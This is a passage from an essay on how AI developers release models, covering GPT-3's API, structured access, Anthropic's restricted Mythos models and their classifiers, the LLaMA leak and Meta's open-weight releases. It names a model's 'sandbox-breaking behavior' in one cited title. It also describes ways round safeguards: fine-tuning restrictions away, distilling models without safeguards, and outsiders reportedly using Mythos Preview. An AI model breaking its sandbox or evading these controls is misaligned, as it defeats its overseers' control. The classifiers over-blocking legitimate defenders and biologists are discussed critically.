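Outsiders cannot easily check how well the NeurIPS ethics reviews work. *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026) states that the conference does not publicly label flagged papers and that authors may publish their ethics reviews only if their papers are accepted. This protects authors from embarrassment, which fits the aim of rewarding candour, but it hides cases that other researchers might learn from.

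ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes all its reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used them to study what authors do after an ethics flag. Flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew. The researchers traced 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn from ICLR and later appeared elsewhere. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they mainly changed the wording. In only 76 cases (17%) did they change their methods or procedures, for instance by removing names from data or restricting its release.

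Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and dropped them after rejection. One of the three authors who agreed to an interview said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers". Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper. Like the guests at the 2019 dinner, Nishi and colleagues also want a review before the research is done.

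The 17% probably understates the effect of ethics review. The study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and it left out accepted papers. At NeurIPS in 2021, neither reviewer found a problem in about a third of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews, so many authors at ICLR may also have had nothing to fix. But even a much higher figure would mean that reviewers seldom change finished research. Most of these flags concerned issues such as privacy, fairness and consent, and the study does not show whether anyone withheld a dangerous result.

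### From publication to deployment

In October 2023 the Partnership returned to the problem it had set aside and published *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The guidance was for companies that provide foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other people use to build products. The advice varied with how capable a model was and how the company meant to release it. The Partnership accepted open release as an option, with precautions such as safety testing and documentation for later users. For frontier models, which might have abilities nobody had yet tested in use, it advised companies to begin with staged release and restricted access, and to consider opening the model only once they were confident they could manage its risks.

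In 2024, after a workshop with GitHub, the Partnership published *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. This time it accepted that open models exist and considered how each party that handles one could reduce the risks, including the original developer, people who adapt the model, websites that host it and companies that build applications on it. The advice suits a world where many capable models are already available, but it is weaker against a determined criminal, who can download the weights and avoid everyone else in the chain.

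Over five years, the Partnership's voluntary guidance shifted from whether a researcher should publish a paper to how a company should launch a model and who should be responsible for it after release. The later guidance recommended staged release, the approach used for GPT-2, as a default for the most capable systems.

### What the laboratories publish now

Norms for conference papers can only govern research that people submit to conferences, and the leading companies now keep much of their most important work out of conferences. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's training data and Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on "strategic" papers are part of a wider pattern of secrecy. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score companies on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because of new questions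 and newly added companies. The companies were especially secretive about training data and computing power, two of the things a rival would most like to know. They publish long reports on their models' abilities and safety tests, so outsiders often learn a good deal about what a model can do but very little about how to build one.

Companies tend to cite safety and competition together, and the Partnership on AI admitted in 2021 that it was hard to tell a legitimate concern about harm from a wish to protect valuable technology. What companies withhold gives some indication of their motive. Learning where a model's training data came from would help a fraudster almost not at all, but it would help a competitor a lot, and perhaps also a copyright holder considering a lawsuit. An embargo on "strategic" papers also sounds commercial. Safety better explains the withholding of the cryptographic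 weaknesses of December 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI identified a particular danger. Companies have rarely told outsiders as specifically what harm would come from publishing training methods in general, and commerce probably explains most of the change.

Whittlestone and Ovadya had hoped that established procedures would stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves. The Partnership proposed that authors disclose who funded a paper and what changes their employer had made to it, though it did not know how anyone would enforce the second disclosure. Neither disclosure would reveal anything about a paper that a company had decided not to publish.

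## The GPT-3 API and the proposal of structured access

OpenAI began offering GPT-3, its most powerful language model at the time, as a commercial service almost a year before the Partnership on AI published its advice on research papers in May 2021. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI did not publish the weights, and customers could use the model only through an API. Shevlane later developed a general theory of safe release from arrangements like this one and called it structured access.

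### How OpenAI controlled GPT-3

OpenAI opened the API in June 2020 to a limited group of approved users, including Reddit and the Middlebury researchers who had tested GPT-2 on extremist writing (OpenAI, 2020). A customer could get GPT-3 to do a new task just by giving it a few examples. By September, OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access (OpenAI, 2020).

OpenAI had to approve customers before they could use the model, and it reviewed their products again before they went live. It asked whether it supported the proposed use, how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it, and what the customer planned to do about misuse. Open-endedness counted heavily because a product that writes large amounts of text on any subject is almost as useful to a propagandist as GPT-3 itself. Customers could reduce the danger by, for example, having a person check the output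 or limiting its length or subject.

OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into three classes. It considered some generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam and targeted political advertising. It judged the rest, including tools for writing social media posts, case by case. OpenAI could enforce these rules because it could see what customers sent to the model. It said it would cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

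OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model. The income would help pay for its research. GPT-3 was so expensive to run that few small businesses could have used a downloaded copy. Finally, OpenAI could respond to misuse, which it could not do once a model was public. It said it "feels inherently safer" to start with an API and widen access over time.

All three reasons favoured the same decision, so the decision doesn't show which one mattered most. The product reviews are better evidence that OpenAI cared about safety, because they took staff time and excluded some paying customers. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. The announcement did not specify whether those products would go through the same review.

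### A model is information and a tool

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, objected that the debate over publication norms treated a model only as information, which a developer either shares or withholds. A model's weights are information that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but people can also run them on a suitable computer as a tool, for example to finish an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it.

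Withholding part of the information works well for facts. A government can reveal how many nuclear warheads it has, for example, and keep other facts about them secret. Withholding works badly for what Shevlane called "how to" information, such as a weapon's blueprint or a program's code, because the same instructions serve good and bad purposes. He wrote that "there exists no sweet spot" at which users know enough to do only good things, since they know either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it however they like.

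Shevlane's example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Some users couldn't use it, but others found substitute code online and got the full chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane accepted that people willing to take this trouble might be more responsible on average, but he thought withholding code was a very imprecise way to control use. His earlier work with Dafoe had shown that it limits how many people can use a finding but not what they can use it for.

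In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary for GovAI, Shevlane connected his proposal with the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time anyone can see a technology's effects on society, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that has kept control of a model can still withdraw it or limit what it does.

Under the structured access Shevlane proposes, the developer still has to tell good uses from bad, which remains difficult. But it can now judge each request separately, may know who is making it, and can correct its own mistakes.

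### Controls on use and on copying

Shevlane divided the necessary controls into two groups. One group, use controls, determines who may use a system and for what. A developer can build these controls into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, one that doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, but this would also make the model worse at harmless medical questions. It could instead vet customers and turn away those who want to diagnose patients. Laboratories that make DNA to order already use this kind of procedure when they screen orders for dangerous sequences.

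Modification and reproduction controls stop people from bypassing the use controls. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the restrictions away, and someone who has the training code and data can retrain the model without penalising unsafe behaviour. Anyone who can easily build the same model can also offer it without restrictions.

Developers can apply both groups of controls to software that runs on the user's own computer, but Shevlane thought the controls would work much better on a model that stays with the developer.

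| Type of control | Model on the user's computer | Model on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Use controls in the software | Training that leaves out a dangerous skill, or a filter on the output | The same, but the developer can update them for everyone |
| Use controls in the procedure | Chosen recipients, or a licence key that expires | Vetting, monitoring, quotas and closing accounts |
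| Modification and reproduction controls | Disguised or encrypted weights | The user never receives the weights, and the developer can vet any fine-tuning |

Researchers had proposed several ways to protect weights on a user's computer. One is to add extra weights that make no difference unless somebody alters them, in which case the model stops working properly. Another is to train the model to perform well only with a secret key. Shevlane called local control "an uphill struggle" but thought it was sometimes necessary, for instance in a self-driving car, which cannot always rely on an internet connection.

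Developers who built products on GPT-3 could add their own restrictions. Shevlane described a chatbot for mathematics questions. Before each user's question, its program would insert a few sample exchanges in which the chatbot answered mathematics questions and declined a question about an American election. GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern. OpenAI could see these examples, so it could notice if the developer later removed them and turned the product into a general chatbot.

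At the time, OpenAI was keen to stop its customers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but in late 2022 it launched its own, ChatGPT. Shevlane saw it as an advantage that developers can change their rules as they learn, because this lets them withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. It also lets them relax a rule just as easily when a new product looks profitable.

### Why GPT-2 was different

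Shevlane classified OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as selective disclosure, not structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

He did count Google's image-recognition API, whose face recognition works only on certain celebrities and is open only to some customers. A developer can also limit access to a model without an API. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about proteins from the COVID-19 virus without letting them run the model. The biologists got useful results, but only for the proteins DeepMind had chosen.

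### A shared hub

Many university laboratories cannot afford to run a controlled service. Shevlane suggested a central organisation, a "GitHub for structured access", to host models from many developers. Its experts would decide which users could access which abilities and check that users followed the rules. This would help small developers and take these decisions away from companies that profit from them.

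Part of Shevlane's idea now exists, since the big cloud-computing companies host models from several developers. For example, partners could use Claude Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, but Anthropic chose the partners. Anthropic has said that an independent body might eventually be the best home for its large cybersecurity projects, which is close to what Shevlane proposed.

### Who gets the power?

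An obvious objection to structured access is that it centralises power. A company that wants to sell its services would decide who may use an important technology and for what, and might not have to account for its decisions to anyone. Shevlane gave three replies.

The first reply was that governments or civil-society bodies could set the rules for access. AI companies need not make every decision themselves, just as shops do not decide whether to sell alcohol to children. This reply describes a possible system, so its strength depends on whether someone sets one up.

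In the second, he used the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom and a power. People who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like, but no power over how others use it. "Democratising" AI can mean letting many people use it, or letting them decide together how others may use it. Open release gives many people use of a model but makes collective control harder, because a shared decision can't bind people who already have their own copies.

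This shows that open release doesn't give the public control, but API users don't have control either unless somebody gives them a vote. Hohfeld's scheme also includes immunity, which Shevlane did not discuss and which means protection from another person's power. People with a downloaded model have something close to an immunity, since the developer cannot raise their price, change their rules or cut them off. This protection is a large part of what supporters of open weights want.

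Shevlane's third reply was that powerful people may gain most from a freely available technology. Police officers benefit from handcuffs because the law lets them make arrests, and making handcuffs available to other people would not give them that authority. An employee cannot use a worker-surveillance system on the boss. The argument is convincing for surveillance but weaker for a general language model, which can give a small firm skills it could not otherwise afford. Shevlane said the question needed much more discussion.

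### What outside researchers can see

Scientists have a different complaint, that an API shows them only a model's answers. Researchers used the GPT-3 API to measure how truthful the model was and to study its biases, but they could not look inside it to find out why it gave a false answer. Access was also limited at first. OpenAI's academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants in 2020, accepted very few, and gave priority to work on fairness and representation.

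Shevlane wanted developers to offer researchers deeper access in several ways:

- **Remote analysis.** Researchers would send in a program that examines the model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results.
- **Earlier versions.** Developers would share copies saved at different points in training, so that researchers could see when an ability or a fault appeared.
- **Special accounts.** Approved researchers would see more of the model than paying customers do, and would agree not to reveal anything that helped people copy it.

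The first proposal works like a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. Nobody knew how much detail a developer could safely give. A summary of activity across a whole layer of the network might reveal little to someone trying to copy the model, while measurements of individual neurons might reveal more.

OpenAI soon let users fine-tune GPT-3 and see its numerical representations of text. By 2026, the clearest progress was in safety testing. That year, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised US government evaluators earlier access, staff to help them and computing power for research.

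This is narrower than what Shevlane proposed. Government testers mainly want to know what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, while he also wanted university scientists to study how models work. The terms of access are not yet uniform. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers and outside evaluators agree on common definitions of "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" access. An evaluator with black-box access sees only the model's answers, while one with white-box access also sees its inner workings. RUSI also warns developers not to let security fears prevent important safety tests.

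Scientists who need to see inside a model can download an open-weight one. Such models have probably met more of the demand for deep access than any developer's research programme. But what scientists learn from them may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

The largest test of structured access so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan a general release. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partner organisations that would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access.

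Partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Mozilla used the model to find and repair 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the main difficulty was now checking, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The company added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, from more than 15 countries. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also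 received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The restriction was meant to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and open-weight models have matched restricted ones within months. A large company can fix a lot in that time, but small ones may gain less because they were not among the first partners and have fewer people to install fixes. They still benefit when a partner fixes software they also use.

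OpenAI's Altman called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". But his own company took a similar precaution by limiting its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted users, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 was for the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. This arrangement is much closer to Shevlane's theory than releasing weaker versions of GPT-2 was.

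Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a request seems to involve hacking or dangerous biology or chemistry, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user is told. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, even for business customers, to spot attacks spread over many requests. It said it would not train models on this data and would record every time an employee looked at it.

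On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5, saying that its safeguards were now strong enough. It published test results, but it had not said beforehand what result would be good enough. OpenAI had not said so for GPT-2 either.

No such control is perfect. A few outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it, and the company expects that people will sometimes get around Fable 5's safeguards.

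| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview for 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for existing users of Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | Both models suspended after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
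| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 for everyone, Mythos 5.2 by application |

### The government order of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

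Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company thought the order was a misunderstanding, because other public models could do what had worried officials. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added a stricter classifier.

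Shevlane had hoped that governments would make decisions about access more legitimate by setting standards for everyone. Instead, a government intervened in one company's product with an order that took effect immediately. He had also suggested that developers could deny AI to governments that would use it for repression, but the order showed that a government can use the same controls to deny AI to other people.

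It also showed why it matters that a downloaded model can't be withdrawn. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and they all lost access on the same day. People with their own copies would have kept them, which is a serious disadvantage if a model turns out to be dangerous but protects users if the order is a mistake.

### Defenders the safeguards turn away

Programmers trying to fix a security flaw and criminals trying to exploit it must both find it first, and they may ask a model for help in the same words. A classifier given only the request cannot tell them apart. Anthropic therefore blocked ambiguous requests and, as a safety margin, many that were probably harmless, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate users. The classifier it added in June flagged even more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

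Anthropic said that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they could still heavily burden a small group. If biologists and security specialists accounted for 4% of sessions, the classifiers could interfere with all of those sessions and the overall figure would still be under 5%. Biologists were nearly in this position at first, because Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model.

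Anthropic has since relaxed the rules. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic presumably thought that most of the blocked requests were harmless. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and they measure blocked requests, not the repairs or experiments that people gave up.

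The other remedy is to check who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lets security professionals with a paid account apply for models that refuse them less often. Since October it has had three levels, and the Project Glasswing partners have moved to one called Specialized Access. A similar programme covers the life sciences, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing useful work in either field can apply for Mythos. Anthropic first planned to lift the biology safeguards for biologists but keep the cyber ones, so that they received only the access their work required.

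Blockport reports that Anthropic asks for a government identity document and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features. Such checks make it harder to pose as a defender, but they also exclude honest people who lack the documents or do not want to share them. An established company can prove its good intentions much more easily than a volunteer who maintains a small free software project. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that Mythos 5 would work inside security products, where customers can have their code checked without using the model directly, and that a $35 million fund would help secure open-source software.

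### Copying a model from its answers

Even if a company keeps a model's weights secret, they can lose much of their value, because a rival can collect the model's answers and train another model to imitate them. Developers call this distillation. The copy may be worse than the original, but it can acquire many of the same abilities. It may not have the original's safeguards, since whoever trains it decides what it should refuse.

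Brundage and colleagues had foreseen this problem in 2018, and Shevlane recommended limiting how many requests each user could send. The limit works only if one person cannot pose as many users. With a limit of 1,000 answers a day, a rival who wanted a million would need almost three years with one account, but only a day with a thousand accounts. Identity checks therefore help protect a model from copying as well as from misuse.

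Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. Fable 5's classifiers look for such attempts and pass suspicious requests to the older model, so copyists who are caught get weaker answers to train on. Identifying them accurately is difficult because they want the same good answers as ordinary customers, and each request may look innocent by itself.

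Preventing distillation also protects Anthropic's income, so safety and commercial motives are as hard to separate here as they were for GPT-3. Preventing distillation also conflicts with research access, because details about how a model reaches its answers can help scientists study its faults but may also make the model easier for rivals to reproduce.

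## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the case for limits on open weights

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers, whom it approved case by case. Meta called this "further democratizing access" to AI research, according to CyberScoop. At the time, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their latest models only through an app or an API, so a rival who wanted to copy one from its answers had to send a great many requests and then train a new model. After LLaMA's weights leaked in March, people could copy the model just by downloading it.

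The weights leaked about a week after Meta began taking requests for them. On 3 March somebody on the anonymous message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent, which lets people download a file from each other's computers instead of from one website. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's confidential AI model. Some 4chan users said they were already running LLaMA on their own machines.

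A Meta spokesperson said the company aimed to share such models with researchers who could help evaluate them. Meta asked GitHub to remove a program for downloading the weights, but people were also sharing them by torrent, which left no central copy to delete. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model (*Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter*, 2023).

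### Weights for approved people only

Solaiman had warned in February 2023, the month Meta released LLaMA, that approving users one by one is an unreliable way to protect a model they can download. Her scale of release options separates how people reach a model, for example through an API or by downloading it, from whether the developer admits everyone or only selected people. LLaMA was downloadable but restricted to approved users, which looked like a compromise between open and closed release.

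The compromise fails if even one recipient passes the file on. Suppose a developer approves 100 people, each with a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 1,000 such people, it is 63%. The developer can lower the risk by approving very few people, but then most of the researchers it wanted to help don't get access.

In terms of Shevlane's theory of structured access, Meta controlled who received LLaMA but could not stop recipients from copying it. When outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic could at least close the accounts they were using.

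After the leak, Meta's conditions mainly restricted people who chose to follow them. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that criminals would use the leaked copy while conscientious researchers respected Meta's rules. A Stanford team that had built Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions held back its weights while discussing their release with Meta.

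The leak showed that vetting can fail to keep weights secret, but it showed little about whether open weights are dangerous, because a model can leak widely and still give criminals little they could not get elsewhere.

### Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, openly and allowed commercial as well as scientific use. The earlier leak had shown that the previous arrangement offered little protection, but it did not force this decision, since Llama 2 itself had not leaked. Meta argued at the launch that many outside developers would test the model and help find and fix its problems.

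In a 2024 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, as Fortune reported. He also gave a commercial reason. Meta earned its money from advertising and did not sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI.

### Seger and colleagues on models too dangerous to open

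Later in 2023, GovAI published the most thorough case for limits, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). The paper argued that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to open-source, at least at first. Aviv Ovadya, who had described the "access ratchet" in 2019, co-wrote the paper, and Shevlane commented on it.

They did not object to the open releases of the time. They thought that open source had so far brought large net benefits in most software and AI, and that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, meaning serious physical harm or disruption of key functions of society. A future model might, for example, help an untrained person obtain a biological weapon or help someone attack a country's infrastructure.

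Supporters of open models often point to open-source software, which has reduced costs, weakened monopolies and improved because outsiders can review the code. Seger and colleagues doubted that outside review would work as well for AI. A programmer who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually identify the faulty lines and write a repair. A model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like code, so finding its weaknesses takes more time and money, and repairs are often difficult to make and install. Criminals who benefit from a flaw will keep using the old version, and people who have built products on it may do the same.

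Attackers also gain more from open weights than from open code. They can study the model to find weaknesses they would otherwise miss, and fine-tune it to add dangerous skills. They can also remove its safety training, and nobody knew how to reliably prevent this. A developer who tests only the original model therefore learns little about what others can turn it into. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to consider such changes before deciding whether to release a model.

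This argument extends Shevlane and Dafoe's claim that AI misuse is harder to patch than a software flaw. Both are weaker for hacking, because defenders can repair the software under attack.

### Other ways to get the benefits

The case for limits depends on the quality of the alternatives as well as on the danger. Open release may have large benefits and still be a mistake if another arrangement provides most of them with less risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening a model brings 100 units of benefit and controlled access brings 80. If opening it also adds 30 units of expected harm, controlled access is better, because the extra benefit is only 20. If controlled access brought only 40 units of benefit, opening the model would add 60 and be worth the harm.

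Seger and colleagues considered three main benefits of openness and suggested other ways to pursue each. They acknowledged that these alternatives had shortcomings, and the table lists an obvious one for each.

| Benefit of openness | Other ways to get it | Shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Deeper access for approved researchers and auditors | The developer may turn away its critics |
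| Faster progress | Secure collaborations, and access designed for people who build products | Outsiders need permission and can lose it |
| Shared control | A wider public role in decisions about AI | Companies have little reason to give up control |

These alternatives were mostly proposals in 2023. For a university scientist who wanted to study the internals of a leading closed model, deep access could not replace open weights unless a company offered it. Seger and colleagues expected that some developers would not adopt such measures voluntarily, and recommended that governments enforce them through liability law, licences or fines when the stakes were high enough.

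They also asked developers, standards bodies and open-source communities to work out together which parts of a model are safe to release. Until there is such a standard, people who accept the argument can still disagree about how it applies to any given model. The marginal-risk framework of 2024 challenged the argument's basis for comparison by focusing on how much an open model adds to what criminals can already use.

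They also thought that a model too dangerous to open now might become safe to release later, once safeguards had improved and society was better prepared. Anyone who wants to keep a model closed for this reason should be able to say what preparation is needed before its release.

### Solaiman's trade-off

Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, and by 2023 she worked at Hugging Face, which hosts open models. On her scale, each step towards openness makes a model easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control. She did not name a level of capability at which developers should stop opening their models. She was at least as concerned about who decides, because only rich organisations, most of them in Western countries, can build the largest models.

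Her example was sexual content, which is acceptable in some cultures and illegal in others. A filter may also fail to distinguish it from ordinary nudity. A company that decides what its model will produce decides for users around the world, most of whom have no say. Seger and colleagues' examples of extreme risk avoid much of this difficulty, since almost nobody thinks it is acceptable to help people make biological weapons. But a developer that keeps a model closed to prevent such weapons also gains control over the disputed cases.

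The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest, because both treat release as a matter of degree. Seger and colleagues' proposals would also weaken Solaiman's trade-off, because if auditors can see much more of a model than the public can, outsiders can examine it closely while the developer keeps control of the weights. But open weights let anyone examine the model without permission, including people the developer would never have approved.

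### The replies from supporters of open models

*Runaway LLaMA* argued that earlier open models, such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B, had done much more good than harm "so far". Seger and colleagues would probably have agreed, but their warning was about more capable models. The good record of weaker models does not answer that warning, although it does mean that Seger and colleagues need to explain when that record will stop being a guide to the effects of more capable ones.

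Zuckerberg made a more ambitious argument in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*: the safest course is to give everyone very capable AI, because people and institutions with competing interests keep each other in check. Someone who alone had a brilliant AI lawyer could win cases without deserving to, but he expects that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. Greg Brockman had suggested something similar at OpenAI in 2016.

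The example compares one owner with universal access, but the usual alternative to open weights is a company that sells access to millions of people, who could all use the AI lawyer without having its weights. Open weights add independence from the company, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a better argument for that than the lawyer example.

Zuckerberg expects wide access to help defenders against hacking more than it helps attackers, because many people will find and fix flaws and because the authorities can run the same models on more computers. This is plausible where defenders can install fixes quickly. He is less sure about biology. He points out that people have long been able to make harmful compounds but have rarely done so, and he wants governments to control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of treatments. If harmful examples begin to appear, he writes,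 "we should adjust our strategy".

A company can respond to new evidence at once if it hosts the model. If it has released the weights, it can only change what it releases next, because, as Seger and colleagues noted, nobody can undo a release. Zuckerberg's advice to wait for evidence is therefore much safer for closed models than for the open ones he is defending.

His third reason is competition between countries. He argues that even a two-month lead is valuable, that delaying American releases by a month could help foreign rivals, and that the United States should produce the best open models. To that end, he wants fewer restrictions on training data, and he defends distillation, which Anthropic tries to prevent, on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. These are reasons for an American company to publish quickly, but a Chinese developer could reason the same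 way. Bostrom had warned that close competition puts anyone who pauses for safety at a disadvantage.

### What Meta opens in 2026

Meta had become more cautious by July 2025, when Zuckerberg said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as VentureBeat reported. When Meta introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it withheld the weights and offered an API only to selected partners. Fortune noted that this made the model even less open than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

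| Model | Introduced | Who can get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers, then everyone after the leak |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Everyone |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Nobody outside Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Everyone since 15 October, as Muse Spark Open |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Everyone |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at launch |
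| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Nobody outside Meta at launch |

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, under a standard open-source licence. Meta said people could run it on their own machines without an internet connection, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. The same day, Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*).

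The strongest models are available only as a service. Meta offered the model described in *Muse Wonder* (2026) through an API and a programming tool. In *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, Constantin (2026) reported that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, and wrote that it had opened a small model but kept its flagship closed. Three days later Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which has 816 billion parameters. A model's age now seems to matter more than its size, since Meta released these weights ten weeks after the model's launch, when it already had two better models.

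The delay resembles the staged release that Seger and colleagues recommended, but it also suits a company that sells its newest model. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that open release did not threaten Meta's income, but developers now pay for Muse Wonder, and publishing its weights would let other companies sell the same service. His essay says that leading laboratories should not keep powerful models for themselves, a standard Meta can meet by selling access. It does not explain why Meta releases the weights of one model and withholds those of another.

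In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it wanted people to be free to run advanced models anywhere, including at home. The model uses about 5% of its parameters for each piece of text and can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most people used to lack the computing power to run a model of this size, but that barrier is becoming much lower.

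Meta gave the open version extra safety training. According to the model card, quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), this was meant to make the model harder to misuse when it is used without other safeguards. Lambert thinks the training lowered the model's score on a general index of ability by about one point. That is a small loss for stopping casual misuse, but the training will not stop someone who is willing to retrain the model.

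The licence requires companies earning more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement if they build the model into their products, and every user has to accept rules on acceptable use. Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

Meta also said the model had met the thresholds its safety framework sets for release. Under a change Zuckerberg announced in August, Meta's independent directors approve the release criteria and check whether each release meets them. This is an improvement on GPT-2, for which OpenAI had set no threshold in advance, although Zuckerberg controls Meta and so has a large say in who sits on its board. Meta published the weights on 15 October and said the full evaluation report would be available soon. Releasing the model before the report would matter less if the model were closed, because Meta could still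 withdraw it if outside readers found a serious mistake in the report.

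## The marginal-risk framework of 2024 and its use by the US government

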